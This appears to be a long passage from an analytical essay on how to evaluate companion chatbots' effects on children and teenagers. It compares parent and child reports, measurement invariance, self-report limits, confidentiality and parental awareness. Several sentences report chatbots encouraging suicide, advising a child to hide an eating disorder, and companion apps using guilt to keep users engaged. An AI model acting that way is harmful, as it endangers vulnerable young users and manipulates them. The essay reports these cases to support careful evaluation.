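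A failed prediction doesn't prove that the disagreement was error, because the evaluator may have guessed the wrong reason for it or chosen a weak criterion. *In the Eye of the Beholder?* (Moens, Weeland and colleagues, 2018) found only small associations between parents' reports of behaviour and what observers saw in 386 Dutch parent-child pairs, but a short observation can easily miss what a parent sees over months. If researchers find no support for their prediction, but also no sign of an unreliable report, an invalid report or mismatched forms, the disagreement is unexplained. The model has no separate category for that result and probably needs one.

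### Where preschoolers misbehaved

*Linking Informant Discrepancies to Observed Variations in Young Children's Disruptive Behavior* (De Los Reyes, Henry and colleagues, 2009) is the main test of the idea that differences between reports reflect differences in setting. The study included 327 children aged 3 to 5 from low-income families, and their mothers. About 39% of the children came from a clinic for disruptive behaviour, and roughly half of the rest had behaviour that worried an adult.

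Each child spent 50 minutes in a laboratory, first with the mother, then with an examiner who joined in, and finally with the same examiner pretending to be busy. All three sessions included tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour, for example by frustrating the child or asking for compliance. Coders rated each child's defiance and anger without knowing which children had disruptive symptoms. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a method like the one Keller's team used, to group the children by these ratings. They found the four groups they had predicted: 153 children who were rarely disruptive, 96 who were disruptive mainly with the mother, 49 mainly with the examiner, and 29 with both.

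Separately, the mothers answered a diagnostic interview and the teachers filled in a symptom checklist. A child with three or more symptoms counted as disruptive. Both reports were available for 288 children. Mothers identified 88 of them and teachers 60, but only 24 were the same children, and kappa was .10. Of the 124 children whom at least one adult identified, the two adults agreed on 19%. (The paper gives 8.3%, which is the share of all 288 children.)

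The researchers expected only mothers to identify the children who misbehaved with their mothers, and only teachers to identify those who misbehaved with the examiner, who stood in for adults outside the family.

| Behaviour in the laboratory | Neither adult | Mother only | Teacher only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely disruptive | 91 | 24 | 13 | 6 | 134 |
| Disruptive with mother | 45 | 26 | 9 | 6 | 86 |
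| Disruptive with examiner | 24 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
| Disruptive with both | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 23 |

De Los Reyes and colleagues compared children who were disruptive with their mothers to children who were rarely disruptive. In the first group, 26 children had been identified by the mother only and 45 by nobody. In the second, the counts were 24 and 91. The odds of being identified by the mother only, rather than by nobody, were therefore about twice as high in the first group (odds ratio 2.19, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.24). Children in the first group were not reliably more likely to be identified by the teacher only. For children who were disruptive with the examiner, the odds ratio was 2.62 for identification by the teacher only and 1.10 for identification by the mother only. For children who were disruptive with both, the odds ratio for identification by both adults was 26.54.

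The researchers had predicted this pattern, but it is modest. The teacher-only result rests on nine children, and its confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 6.86. The interval for the ratio of 26.54 runs from 6 to 117. Of the 100 children in the table whom only one adult identified, 35 had the matching pattern in the laboratory, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Another 37 were rarely disruptive in the laboratory at all. So setting explains some of these disagreements, but the study gives little help in interpreting the disagreement about any particular child.

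The researchers also tested two rival explanations. The first was that adults agree about severe cases and disagree about mild ones. Among 106 children whom a parent or teacher had rated as impaired, impairment was not significantly related to the laboratory groups, although a sample that size could miss a moderate relationship. The second was that harsh or unresponsive mothers provoke misbehaviour that nobody else sees. Adding observed parenting to the analysis moved only two children to a different group, so the groups were stable, but parenting could still be the reason some children misbehaved only with their mothers.

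The groups were less stable over time. A year later, the researchers were able to reassess 88 of the children who had been disruptive with their mothers. Only 11 were still in that group, and 73 had become rarely disruptive. The study also falls short of the standard that De Los Reyes set with different colleagues four years later, because mothers and teachers did not complete matching forms. The teachers' checklist was fairly unreliable, with retest correlations of .56 for oppositional symptoms and .41 for conduct symptoms.

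The study's strengths are its advance prediction and blind observers, which most research on disagreement lacks. But it covers only preschoolers, visible misbehaviour and two adults. De Los Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for diverging operations comes from externalising behaviour, which researchers can easily observe in different settings. Nobody has an equally good laboratory test for a teenager who feels fine while talking to a chatbot at night but miserable the next morning.

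*Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques* cites a study of adolescents in acute psychiatric care. Those whose parents reported serious internalising problems that the adolescents did not report were especially likely to receive standing antipsychotic medication and locked-door seclusion. The disagreement therefore predicted important differences in treatment. But staff may have chosen these treatments partly because of what parents told them, in which case the treatments are not an independent check on the parents' reports.

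### The dispute over measurement invariance

Before comparing two people's scores, many psychologists want to know whether the questionnaire works the same way for both. This property is called measurement invariance, and researchers usually test it at three levels. Configural invariance means the same questions belong together for each informant. Metric invariance means each question is as closely related to the underlying trait, such as anxiety, for both informants. Scalar invariance means a parent and a child who perceive the same amount of anxiety are equally likely to endorse each question.

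If "worries a lot" is a sign of anxiety on the child's form but of conscientiousness on the parent's, the two scores measure different things, and the gap between them isn't a disagreement. Olino and colleagues argued that researchers had spent decades looking for the causes of disagreement without first checking whether both forms measured the same thing. They tested a 41-item anxiety questionnaire that nearly 500 mothers and a similar number of children completed when the children were 9, and again at 12.

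Their summary says that no type of anxiety had both an acceptable fit and at least partial metric and scalar invariance across mothers and children. Their detailed results at age 9 are more mixed. The questions about panic failed at the first level, and the children's answers about separation anxiety did not form a coherent scale. But the social anxiety questions passed all three levels with hardly any loss of fit, and the generalised anxiety questions passed once the researchers allowed most of them to have different thresholds for mothers and children. Different thresholds mainly affect how high the scores are, so they would not explain why mothers and children rank the same children differently.

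In *Parent and youth report of youth anxiety*, Dirks, Weersing and colleagues found evidence that the same questionnaire is invariant across parents and young people. A questionnaire that fails an invariance test in one sample may therefore pass in another.

In 2022, De Los Reyes and three colleagues called for a moratorium on using these tests to detect informant discrepancies in youth mental health. Their paper, *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, starts from Roger Millsap's textbook definition, under which a measure should work the same way across conditions that are irrelevant to what it measures. For example, an applicant's ethnicity is irrelevant to the ability a law school entrance exam tests, so a question that is harder for one ethnic group than for equally able applicants from another is biased and should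 be removed.

Researchers ask both parents and children because each can see different things. If parents and teenagers answer a question differently because the behaviour occurs only at school, a researcher who deletes that question loses the information that justified asking both. The paper lists 12 recent studies that it argues should not have used the technique. According to the paper, such tests would be acceptable only if the evidence "flipped", meaning that critics found serious flaws in the research linking disagreement to setting and also produced better studies of bias that separate a parent's distorted view from the real effects of the parent's depression on the child.

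The paper calls its case "open and shut", which is too strong. De Los Reyes helped write the moratorium call, the Operations Triad Model and the preschool study. Other teams have found supporting results, but the preschool findings are modest, and the paper accepts that some discrepancies may reflect bias. Its best point is the narrower one that an invariance test can show that a question works differently for two informants, but not why.

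In the British cohort study, none of the four scales passed the full scalar test, so the researchers allowed one or two of the five questions on each scale to work differently for parents and adolescents. On the emotional scale, these were the questions about having many worries and being nervous in new situations. They had by far the largest gaps, at 0.52 and 0.60 points on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 for the other three questions. Together, they accounted for about 70% of the raw difference between parents and adolescents, and the adjusted estimate leaves out their extra gap.

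The adjustment seems right for "nervous or clingy", since the item means different things on the two forms. It is much less clearly right for "many worries". The adolescent's version, "I worry a lot", is close to the parent's wording, and a parent might not see that an adolescent is worried. If hidden worry caused the gap, the adjustment removed a real finding. The adjustment also changed which scale had the larger parent-adolescent gap. In raw scores, the gap was about 0.64 standard deviations for emotional symptoms and 0.46 for conduct problems, but after adjustment it was larger for conduct problems.

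Evaluators can run the test and treat a failure as something to explain, which is less drastic than a moratorium. *Parent–adolescent discrepancies in perceptions of parental warmth* found that mothers and adolescents gave different weight to a question about whether the mother cares about and encourages the child's thoughts. The researchers kept the question, let its weight differ between the two groups, and suggested that having a parent take their ideas seriously may matter differently to adolescents who are working out who they are. That explanation is still a guess and would need its own criterion. An evaluator who asks Nora and her father whether she "relies on" a chatbot could first match the wording, then report the results with and without any question that works differently for the two of them, and delete that question only if there is evidence that it is at fault.

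## What the young user can report

Nora's father can't observe her feelings directly, even if his questionnaire is worded to match hers. He can see her leave the table early, but he learns that she is lonely at school, ashamed about the falling-out, or comforted by a conversation at midnight only if she tells him or it happens to show. Anyone reading the log has much the same problem, because Nora can type that she is fine when she isn't. This is the main reason to ask her, and it applies most strongly to the feelings a companion chatbot is most likely to change.

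Varni, Limbers and Burwinkle (2007), in *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, make the same argument about medical trials. They quote draft guidance from the US drug regulator that "some treatment effects are known only to the patient", and criticize most trials in children for not asking the children. They also cite a meta-analysis of quality-of-life questionnaires in which parents and children agreed fairly well about physical activity and functioning (correlations above .50) but poorly about emotional and social life (correlations below .30). A parent's report is therefore a weaker substitute for the child's on emotional and social life, which is harder to see from outside.

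Poor agreement doesn't prove that the child is right, though. Nora's access to her own feelings helps an evaluator only if she is able and willing to report them.

### From what age children can answer

Varni and his colleagues analysed answers from 8,591 children aged 5 to 16 to the PedsQL, a 23-item questionnaire about physical, emotional, social and school life. They checked internal consistency, which is how well a child's answers to related questions go together, measured from 0 to 1. Most of the scales reached .70, the usual minimum for comparing groups, even among five-year-olds. The total score's consistency was close to or above .90, the level recommended for judging an individual child. At every age, healthy children also reported a better quality of life than chronically ill children, usually by a medium or large margin.

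The researchers conclude that children can report on their own quality of life from the age of 5. But only 45 of the 2,627 chronically ill children had a mental health condition, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a five-year-old can report loneliness. About 70% of the sample answered by post, and the instructions told parents of children aged 5 to 7 to help their child with the form after completing their own.

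Who helps a young child answer a questionnaire may matter a great deal. *Parental presence is associated with parent–child agreement in quality of life assessment* (Hartman, Emons and Oort, 2026) compared two groups of Dutch children aged 5 to 7 who answered the PedsQL, a quality of life questionnaire. 197 children answered at home, where a parent read out the questions and wrote down the answers, and 106 answered at school with a trained student. Internal consistency was below .70 on all four scales in both groups, and was only .33 for emotional questions at school. Correlations between parents' and children's scores were .31 to .55 at home, but −.23 to .06 at school, where the two reports were almost unrelated.

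Children who answered at home also rated their social, school and physical lives 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations higher than children who answered at school. Hartman and colleagues think parents probably helped by explaining questions and prompting memories, and they advise caution about answers that young children give without a parent. But the parents had just filled in their own forms, and their opinions may have influenced their children's answers. The study can't separate help from influence. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers agreed with each school which classes would answer where. The researchers accept that closer agreement doesn't establish greater validity.

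Young children also tend to base their answers on the current day. One five-year-old in the Dutch study reported trouble walking but no trouble running, and explained that she had tripped in the schoolyard earlier that day.

*Enhancing validity, reliability and participation in self-reported health outcome measurement for children* (Coombes, Bristowe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 81 studies of how children handle questions about their own health. The findings suggest rough limits on what children can report.

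| Age | Answer options | Period the child can report on |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | No reliable self-report | None |
| 5 to 7 | Two, such as yes or no | The present |
| 8 and over | Three, and often four or five | The past week, and often the past four weeks |

By these limits, the PedsQL is too demanding for its youngest users, because it gives five-year-olds three answer options and covers the past month. Interviews in one of the reviewed studies suggested that children under 8 don't understand what a week is. A five-year-old's answers could be consistent with each other but describe only that afternoon.

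Age is also only a rough guide. In a Kenyan study that Coombes and colleagues include, teenagers aged 13 to 18 struggled to tell four answer options apart. The pictures on a form can also shift the answers. Children reported more pain on scales that started with a smiling face than on scales that started with a neutral one, apparently because a smile suggests happiness as well as the absence of pain. An app that asks children to rate a conversation by choosing a smiley could well have a similar problem.

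By early adolescence, inconsistent answers are much less of a worry. Kim's team found internal consistency above .90 for stress, anxiety and social isolation in their sample of 11- to 15-year-olds. Some children this age still tend to agree with statements on a form regardless of their content. *Self‐Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* describes a large study of 10- to 20-year-olds in which the same five personality traits appeared at every age once the researchers corrected for this tendency. The answers were still less coherent at 10 than at 20. An evaluator can guard against the tendency to agree by wording questions in both directions, such as by asking Nora whether she can stop chatting when she wants to and, later, whether she finds it hard to stop.

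### Liking it, trusting it, feeling better and doing better

When Nora says "it helps," she might mean that she likes the chatbot, that she trusts it, that she feels better after using it, or that she has been doing better over the past two months.

A young user can say directly whether she likes a chatbot. Questions about trust need to be more specific, because she may trust the chatbot to keep a secret but not trust its advice, or the reverse. To find out whether she feels better after a conversation, an evaluator should ask about her mood both before and after it. An evaluator who asks only afterwards can't tell relief from a good mood she already had.

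The hardest question for Nora to answer is whether she has been doing better for months, because she would have to remember how she was, compare it with now and decide what made the difference. Asking about her mood and daily life every week or two and working out the change from her answers is more sensible. In the studies that Coombes's team reviewed, children's recollections matched their daily diaries best over periods of 7 to 14 days. Even a steady improvement wouldn't show that the chatbot caused it, since Nora might have made up with her friends.

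Kim and colleagues asked about liking and trust, but not about changes in mood or progress over months. They showed American adolescents and parents two conversations in which a student complains that a project group ignored their ideas. The relational chatbot says it is "always here to listen", much like the reply Nora received, while the transparent one is more impersonal and talks about what many students go through. The researchers matched the conversations for length and type of advice and randomised their order. Adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

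| Average rating by adolescents | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim's team conclude that the relational style made the chatbot seem more human, likeable, trustworthy and close, while adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful. But the gap in helpfulness was 0.41 points, larger than the 0.31-point gap in trust, and the fact that it wasn't statistically significant in the adjusted analysis (p = .082) doesn't show that the styles were equally helpful. The trust result is also less secure than the results for likeability and closeness, which remained after the researchers adjusted for adolescents' experience of AI and their diagnoses. The researchers measured trust, closeness and helpfulness with one question each, and the trust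 question didn't specify what the adolescent would trust the chatbot to do.

Among the 253 adolescents who chose a style or said both were equally good, 66.8% preferred the relational style, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% had no preference. The figures for 264 parents were 53.4%, 28.8% and 17.8%. Parents were about twice as likely as adolescents to prefer the transparent chatbot, which kept its distance, although most still chose the friendlier, relational one. The adolescent percentages leave out 27 who didn't want to talk to either chatbot. With them included, about 60% of adolescents preferred the relational style.

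It isn't entirely clear what the parents were choosing. According to the paper's introduction, they picked a style for their child, but according to its description of the procedure, participants picked the one they would use in their own lives. A parent might reasonably choose differently in each case.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot seemed to be having a harder time. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6, about half a standard deviation below the 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style. Parents also rated their friendships about 4 points lower than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally. The adolescents themselves reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety. The result for social isolation was borderline, and the paper gives two different sets of statistics for it.

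Parents' ratings of relationships showed the same pattern as the adolescents' reports of distress, but their ratings of depressive symptoms did not. The relationship finding is arguably sturdier than the distress findings. The adolescent chose the chatbot and the parent rated the relationships, so a teenager who answers every question gloomily couldn't have produced that link alone, whereas the adolescent reported preference, stress and anxiety. The link with stress also weakened when the researchers adjusted for AI use and diagnoses.

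None of this shows what a relational chatbot does to a lonely teenager. The adolescents spent a few minutes reading other people's conversations, which is different from talking to a chatbot most nights for two months. The survey also took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether unhappy adolescents are drawn to friendlier chatbots or whether friendlier chatbots had made some of them unhappier. The second is possible because 58% had already used a companion app.

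### Attachment to something that answers back

Researchers measuring a child's attachment to a chatbot often borrow from studies of television. In 1956 Horton and Wohl coined the term "parasocial" for the feeling of knowing a performer who doesn't know you. Later questionnaires for young children ask whether the child treats a favourite character as a person, believes it is real and feels attached to it.

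Georgetown University's *Recently Completed Surveys* describes a study that applied this approach to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The researchers analysed parents' answers about 58 children aged 3 to 10. Parents may have to answer for a three-year-old, but an older child is often the better source because the questions concern one of the things the child knows best.

Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025), in *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?*, examined whether these measures suit chatbots. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the paper, describes a review of 24 studies that found the measures largely unsuitable. According to the summary, existing scales use the same items across wide age ranges, often rely on parents, and concentrate on friendly feelings towards one favourite character. They barely cover chatbots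 that play a romantic partner or an enemy, or how a chatbot's mood affects the child's.

In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) goes further and argues against calling relationships with chatbots parasocial. The parasocial encounter Horton and Wohl described was "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer", whereas a chatbot and its user each respond to what the other has just written. Banks warns that researchers who assume a one-sided relationship will choose the wrong variables and miss how people set boundaries with a chatbot or repair their trust in it.

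This is a good objection to the scales, because a questionnaire about a cartoon character doesn't need to cover whether the character contacts the child first or makes the child feel guilty for leaving. Those questions matter for chatbots. Kim's team cite research on companion apps that use guilt to influence people, and Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created, has sent people emails from new characters to draw them back.

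Banks is less convincing on whether it matters that the chatbot feels nothing. Banks counts any exchange as reciprocal if each side's contribution depends on the other's. Banks replies to critics that people also read inner lives into their dogs, and that users who form close relationships with chatbots know they are talking to machines. Evaluators would need to check that this last claim holds for children before relying on it. Adolescents in Kim's study rated the relational chatbot 4 out of 5 for human-likeness, although they could have been describing only how it writes.

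An evaluator can leave the relationship unnamed and ask Nora separately whether she goes to the chatbot first when she is upset, whether she thinks it cares about her, and what she would do if it disappeared. She could depend on it heavily while knowing that it has no feelings, and a single attachment score would not show that. Researchers have begun to build scales specifically for chatbots, including one in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), but a scale that works for adults still needs testing with children.

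Friendship may not be the right starting point for understanding how young people use chatbots. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied discussions among 4,172 members of Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat service. Half of the most engaged members were aged 13 to 17, and 59% had created their own characters. The researchers grouped what these users wanted into restoration (help with managing emotions), exploration (creative experiments) and transformation (working out who they are). The characters ranged from "Soothers" to "Tricksters" and "Dark Souls". Earlier studies they cite found that young people often see chatbots as a game, an interactive diary or a way of coping, not as a best friend.

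A teenager who spends an evening arguing with a villain she invented might get a lot out of it even if she scores low on a friendship scale. She is also the best person to ask whether a disturbing scene was a game. But users described these gains to other enthusiasts, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's wellbeing improved. People who had quit because the app made them miserable were presumably less likely to post on its official server. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters, so young users may no longer have access to some of what they valued.

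### Who might see the answer

A teenager who can answer accurately may still decide not to, especially if a parent might find out. One study in the review by Coombes's team surveyed 2,444 American adolescents aged 12 to 17 by telephone about smoking. When an automated system asked the questions, an estimated 8.3% were current smokers, compared with 4.5% when a human interviewer did. Adolescents also reported less smoking when a parent was present. Those who smoke may spend less time at home with their parents, which could explain some of that difference, but the gap between the automated and human interviews is harder to explain without concealment.

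Young people give similar answers on computers and on paper for most topics. The exceptions are mainly sensitive subjects such as stress, alcohol and tobacco, which they tend to report more often on a computer. A late-night attachment to a chatbot is probably a sensitive subject too. Evaluators should use the same method for everyone rather than let families choose. In a German survey, the adolescents who chose to answer online came from richer and better-educated homes, so any difference between their answers and the others' could have come from the method or from the families.

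Evidence about confidentiality in chatbot research is thin. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, cite earlier research that found children may withhold sensitive information when researchers can't assure confidentiality. They also cite a study suggesting that requiring parental consent skews samples, because the young people at highest risk are the least likely to take part. Both studies predate companion chatbots, but there is little reason to expect teenagers to be more open about a chatbot they have kept secret.

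Selective parental consent and underreporting by teenagers compound each other. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 teenagers feel worse after talking to a chatbot. If 40% of their parents agree to the study, compared with 80% of the other teenagers' parents, the sample contains 40 teenagers who feel worse and 720 who don't. Consent alone has reduced the share who feel worse from 10% to 5.3%. If half of those 40 hide it in the survey, the measured share falls to 2.6%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias.

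Kim's study was vulnerable to both problems. The researchers recruited parents online, and the parents then passed a link to their children, so no adolescent could take part without a parent knowing. Just over half of the parents had used a companion app themselves, so the sample may have included relatively few who disapproved of such apps.

Evaluators can reduce concealment by letting adolescents answer alone on their own device, away from home if possible, and by recording whether anyone else was in the room. If younger children need help with questions about their family, a trained assistant is safer than a parent. Before the first question, the evaluator should explain in plain words who will see the answers. Evaluators can't promise complete secrecy, because a disclosure of suicidal plans has to reach someone who can help. They should tell adolescents about that exception in advance,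 even though it may make some less open, and some already deny suicidal thoughts that their parents report.

Consent is harder to fix. Where the law and an ethics committee allow it, older adolescents could consent to a low-risk, anonymous survey themselves, or the evaluator could notify parents and let them opt their child out. If written parental consent is unavoidable, the evaluator can at least compare participants with everyone who was invited, using whatever anonymous information the school or company holds. Reweighting the sample by age and sex won't correct for the missing teenagers if they differ from participants in having trouble at home.

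Having the chatbot ask the questions itself would be cheap and quick, but the answers may be too favorable. The telephone study is weak evidence that teenagers would be more honest with a chatbot, because its automated system had no relationship with the adolescents and wasn't asking about itself. If a chatbot has told Nora it will always be there for her and then asks whether it has been helpful, she may feel pressure to say yes. Kim's findings make this plausible, since warm language alone raised adolescents' ratings of likeability and closeness. Nora might also assume that the company reads her answers, or that a complaint would change how the chatbot treats her.

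It is safer to ask users on a separate form outside the app, in neutral language and preferably under the name of someone other than the company. A company that still wants to use its chatbot could first randomly assign users to answer the same questions in the chat or on the separate form. If the average ratings are higher in the chat, the difference is an estimate of how much asking there inflates them.

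## What a parent or guardian can report

Nora's father will probably notice that she has stopped coming downstairs after dinner, even if she leaves this out of a questionnaire. Parents also know when a child's light goes off, when the school phones, and which friends no longer visit. They remember what the child was like two years ago, which helps them judge whether a 14-year-old's silence at breakfast is new. An evaluator who first meets Nora two months after she installed the app doesn't have this baseline. Nora's own answers can't replace it, because children's memories of how they felt are dependable for a few weeks at most.

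Parents also sometimes notice problems that a child denies. Many miss suicidal thoughts that their children would disclose if asked, but some report suicidal thoughts that their child denies having had. In the Reddit posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, one parent found messages encouraging suicide in a daughter's chat history, and another described a chatbot that had told a child how to hide an eating disorder. A child who is hiding an eating disorder is unlikely to mention it in a survey.

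### Signs, not feelings

Parents are less reliable when an evaluator asks how the child feels. *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advice to companies that test medical products, distinguishes observer reports from proxy reports. In an observer report, someone who sees the patient in everyday life describes signs, events or behaviour. In a proxy report, that person answers as if they were the patient.

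The FDA discourages proxy reports even when the patient is too young to answer, and recommends asking about behaviour instead. In its main example, a parent can report how often a child scratches, but only the child knows how bad the itch is. The FDA accepts asking a parent how often they saw the child holding their stomach in the last hour, but lists "My child felt sad when they had pain" as a proxy item. In earlier draft guidance, it gave "feeling depressed" as an example of something that only the patient knows.

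Many standard questionnaires for parents mix the two. "Nervous or clingy in new situations", from the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, asks about clinging, which a parent can see, and nervousness, which a parent has to infer. An evaluator could rewrite the questions for Nora's father like this:

| Asks him to infer | Asks what he saw |
|---|---|
| Is Nora lonely? | On how many days last week did she see a friend outside school? |
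| Is she too attached to the chatbot? | How many times last week did she leave a family meal early with her phone? |
| Is it making her anxious at night? | On how many nights was her light on after midnight? |
| Is it harming her schoolwork? | How many missing assignments has the school told you about this month? |

The questions on the right have clearer answers, but those answers don't show the reason for the behaviour. Nora's light could be on because she is revising for an exam. In the FDA's worked example, a company uses a behaviour in a trial only after its research shows that the behaviour gives information about the symptom. A chatbot evaluator would need similar evidence before treating late nights as a sign of distress.

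The guidance also recommends that the same observer answer throughout a study where possible, and that researchers record who answered each time. If Nora's parents are separated, and her mother fills in the form in September and her father in December, an apparent decline may only reflect the change of informant.

The rule isn't binding even on drug companies, and applying it strictly to chatbots would lose some information. Parents' ratings of internalising problems do correlate with their children's, though only weakly, and a parent who says "she isn't herself" may be responding to a tone of voice that no questionnaire covers. An evaluator can still ask for the parent's interpretation, provided they keep it separate from the observations and don't count it as a measurement of the child's mood.

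### Whether parents know about the chatbot

Parents can't report on chatbot use they don't know about. Between 25 September and 9 October 2025, Pew Research Center asked 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, about chatbots. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, 31% said they didn't, and 5% had not heard of them. Of the parents, 51% said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said their teenager didn't, 28% weren't sure, and 4% had not heard of chatbots.

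McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, describe the difference between 64% and 51% as a gap between parents' perceptions and what teenagers are actually doing. This assumes the teenagers answered accurately, which is reasonable but uncertain because the survey company recruited them through their parents. A more serious problem is that the difference doesn't show how often a parent and teenager in the same family disagree.

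The 13 points are what remains after one kind of mismatch cancels out another:

13 = (teenager says yes, parent doesn't) − (parent says yes, teenager doesn't)

The first group could be 13% of pairs and the second 0%, or 40% and 27%. The table shows these two extremes for 100 pairs, rounded so that the parents' answers add up to 100. Both match Pew's totals.

| | Parent says yes | Parent says no | Parent unsure or had not heard of chatbots |
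|---|---|---|---|
| **Least conflict:** teenager uses chatbots | 51 | 0 | 13 |
| **Least conflict:** teenager does not | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| **Most conflict:** teenager uses chatbots | 15 | 18 | 31 |
| **Most conflict:** teenager does not | 36 | 0 | 0 |

No parent contradicts their teenager in the first case, while 54 do in the second. The truth is presumably much closer to the first, because parents who say yes have usually seen something, but the totals alone can't establish that. The survey data could, because Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* describes the sample as 1,458 matched pairs. Counting the pairs in each cell of such a table would answer the question.

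The totals do show that in at least 13% of pairs, the teenager reports using chatbots and the parent didn't say so. Angelo's (2026) *Fortune* headline for *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* goes further, adding that "many parents don't know it". In its published questions, Pew asked parents whether their teenager ever used chatbots and whether they would accept various uses, but not whether the teenager used them for schoolwork.

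"Not sure" needs its own category because a parent who isn't sure, unlike one who says no, hasn't made a claim that could be wrong. Counting unsure parents as noes would treat uncertainty as disagreement and make parents seem to underestimate chatbot use. Dropping them would make parents in the same survey seem to overestimate it, because 74% of those who gave a definite answer said yes, compared with 64% of teenagers. Parents may be surer when their teenager does use chatbots, so the 74% isn't an estimate for all teenagers. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. That figure could also include both parents who said no and parents who weren't sure.

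For wellbeing, it matters more whether parents know what their teenager uses the chatbot for. Pew found that 12% of all teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. Only 18% of parents would be okay with their teenager getting emotional support this way, while 58% would not and 20% weren't sure. These figures compare what teenagers do with what parents would accept, so they aren't an informant discrepancy either. But they suggest that a teenager who confides in a chatbot will often have a parent who objects, which is a reason not to tell them. Forty-two percent of parents said they never talked with their teenager about chatbots.

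### What parents notice, and what they make of it

Berkane's team provide the most detailed comparison of what parents and teenagers say about AI companions. They collected every post from two teenagers' forums and six parenting forums between January 2023 and mid-July 2026, over 3.2 million posts. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,628 relevant posts. Researchers read a sample to develop a list of 20 categories, and a second language model applied it to the whole set.

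The headline contrasts, on sexual content and emotional support, look different beside the figures for how often each group described those uses at all.

| Content of post | Teenagers (1,489 posts) | Parents (139 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Names emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Describes romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Raises sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |

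Berkane and colleagues' explanation is that parents report what they can see from outside the conversation, and several other results fit it. Teenagers named a companion app in 49% of their posts and parents in 24%, but the two groups named general assistants such as ChatGPT about equally often. Parents named one companion app, PolyBuzz, more often than teenagers did, and nearly always in a post about discovering it on a child's phone. How parents responded to AI companions also depended on what they could see. Of their posts, 39% described restricting use and 37% described supervision, mostly reading chat logs, while only 3% described using the chatbot together with the child. One parent who relied on the logs added that their daughter was deleting chats.

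Visibility can't be the whole explanation, though. Parents described emotional support or advice in 27 posts but named emotional support as a benefit in only seven, mostly about young children. Teenagers described romantic or sexual use in a quarter of their posts but rarely called it a risk. Both groups had noticed these uses and judged them differently. Giving parents better information during an evaluation would therefore help those who haven't seen a use, but wouldn't necessarily change the minds of those who have seen it and disapprove.

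The groups also raised different worries within the same category. Social displacement, where time with an AI replaces time with people, came up in about 9% of each group's posts. Teenagers wrote about losing contact with friends, partners and parents, while parents mostly wrote about children no longer talking to them. Loneliness was prominent in the teenagers' accounts but largely absent from the parents'. A few teenagers objected to what chatbots told them about ideal bodies, but no parents raised this.

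Besides comparing unrelated families, the study used a filter that accepted any post naming a companion app, even a complaint that the app was down. Teenagers named these apps twice as often, so their posts probably include more passing mentions, which would lower all of their percentages. This would exaggerate the difference on sexual content and understate the one on emotional support.

The small sample of 139 parenting posts matters less for the largest differences. If the posts were a random sample, the 5% figure for emotional support would have a range of roughly 2.5% to 10%, still far below 27%. The language model's coding is a bigger concern. On 100 test posts, it agreed closely with the human coders on sexual content (kappa = .85) but only moderately on emotional support as a benefit (.57). Berkane and colleagues expect its errors to affect both groups similarly, so that they partly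 cancel out. That may not hold if teenagers write "it calmed me down" and parents write "she seems to like it". The model coded descriptions of emotional support or advice more reliably (.76), and the groups differed much less in that category.

### One alarming message or a pattern

Parents and professionals may judge the same conversation differently. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, after five pilot interviews. Each person in the main study was assigned four excerpts from Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21, and commented on what seemed beneficial or worrying.

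The parents tended to judge risk from single events, and often called a whole exchange high risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious reply. The experts asked how often something recurred, whether it was getting worse, and how much time the young person spent on it. In Nora's case, a parent might fix on the chatbot's one remark that it would always be there for her. An expert would ask whether it had made similar remarks before, and whether she was seeing less of other people.

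The two groups also disagreed about when a company should tell parents. Most of the experts would alert them only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, because teenagers who expect surveillance stop confiding. Many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters. One expert thought any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling, while another would respond to a passing mention with a hotline number and involve parents if it became a pattern.

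This small interview study had no young participants and no information about what happened to the teenagers in the excerpts, so it can't show whose judgments were more accurate. Participants may also have focused on events because short excerpts contain few patterns, although they had links to the full conversations. Parents can see patterns when they have the conversations to read. One parent in the Reddit study read back through a chat history and described how it began harmlessly and gradually became explicit.

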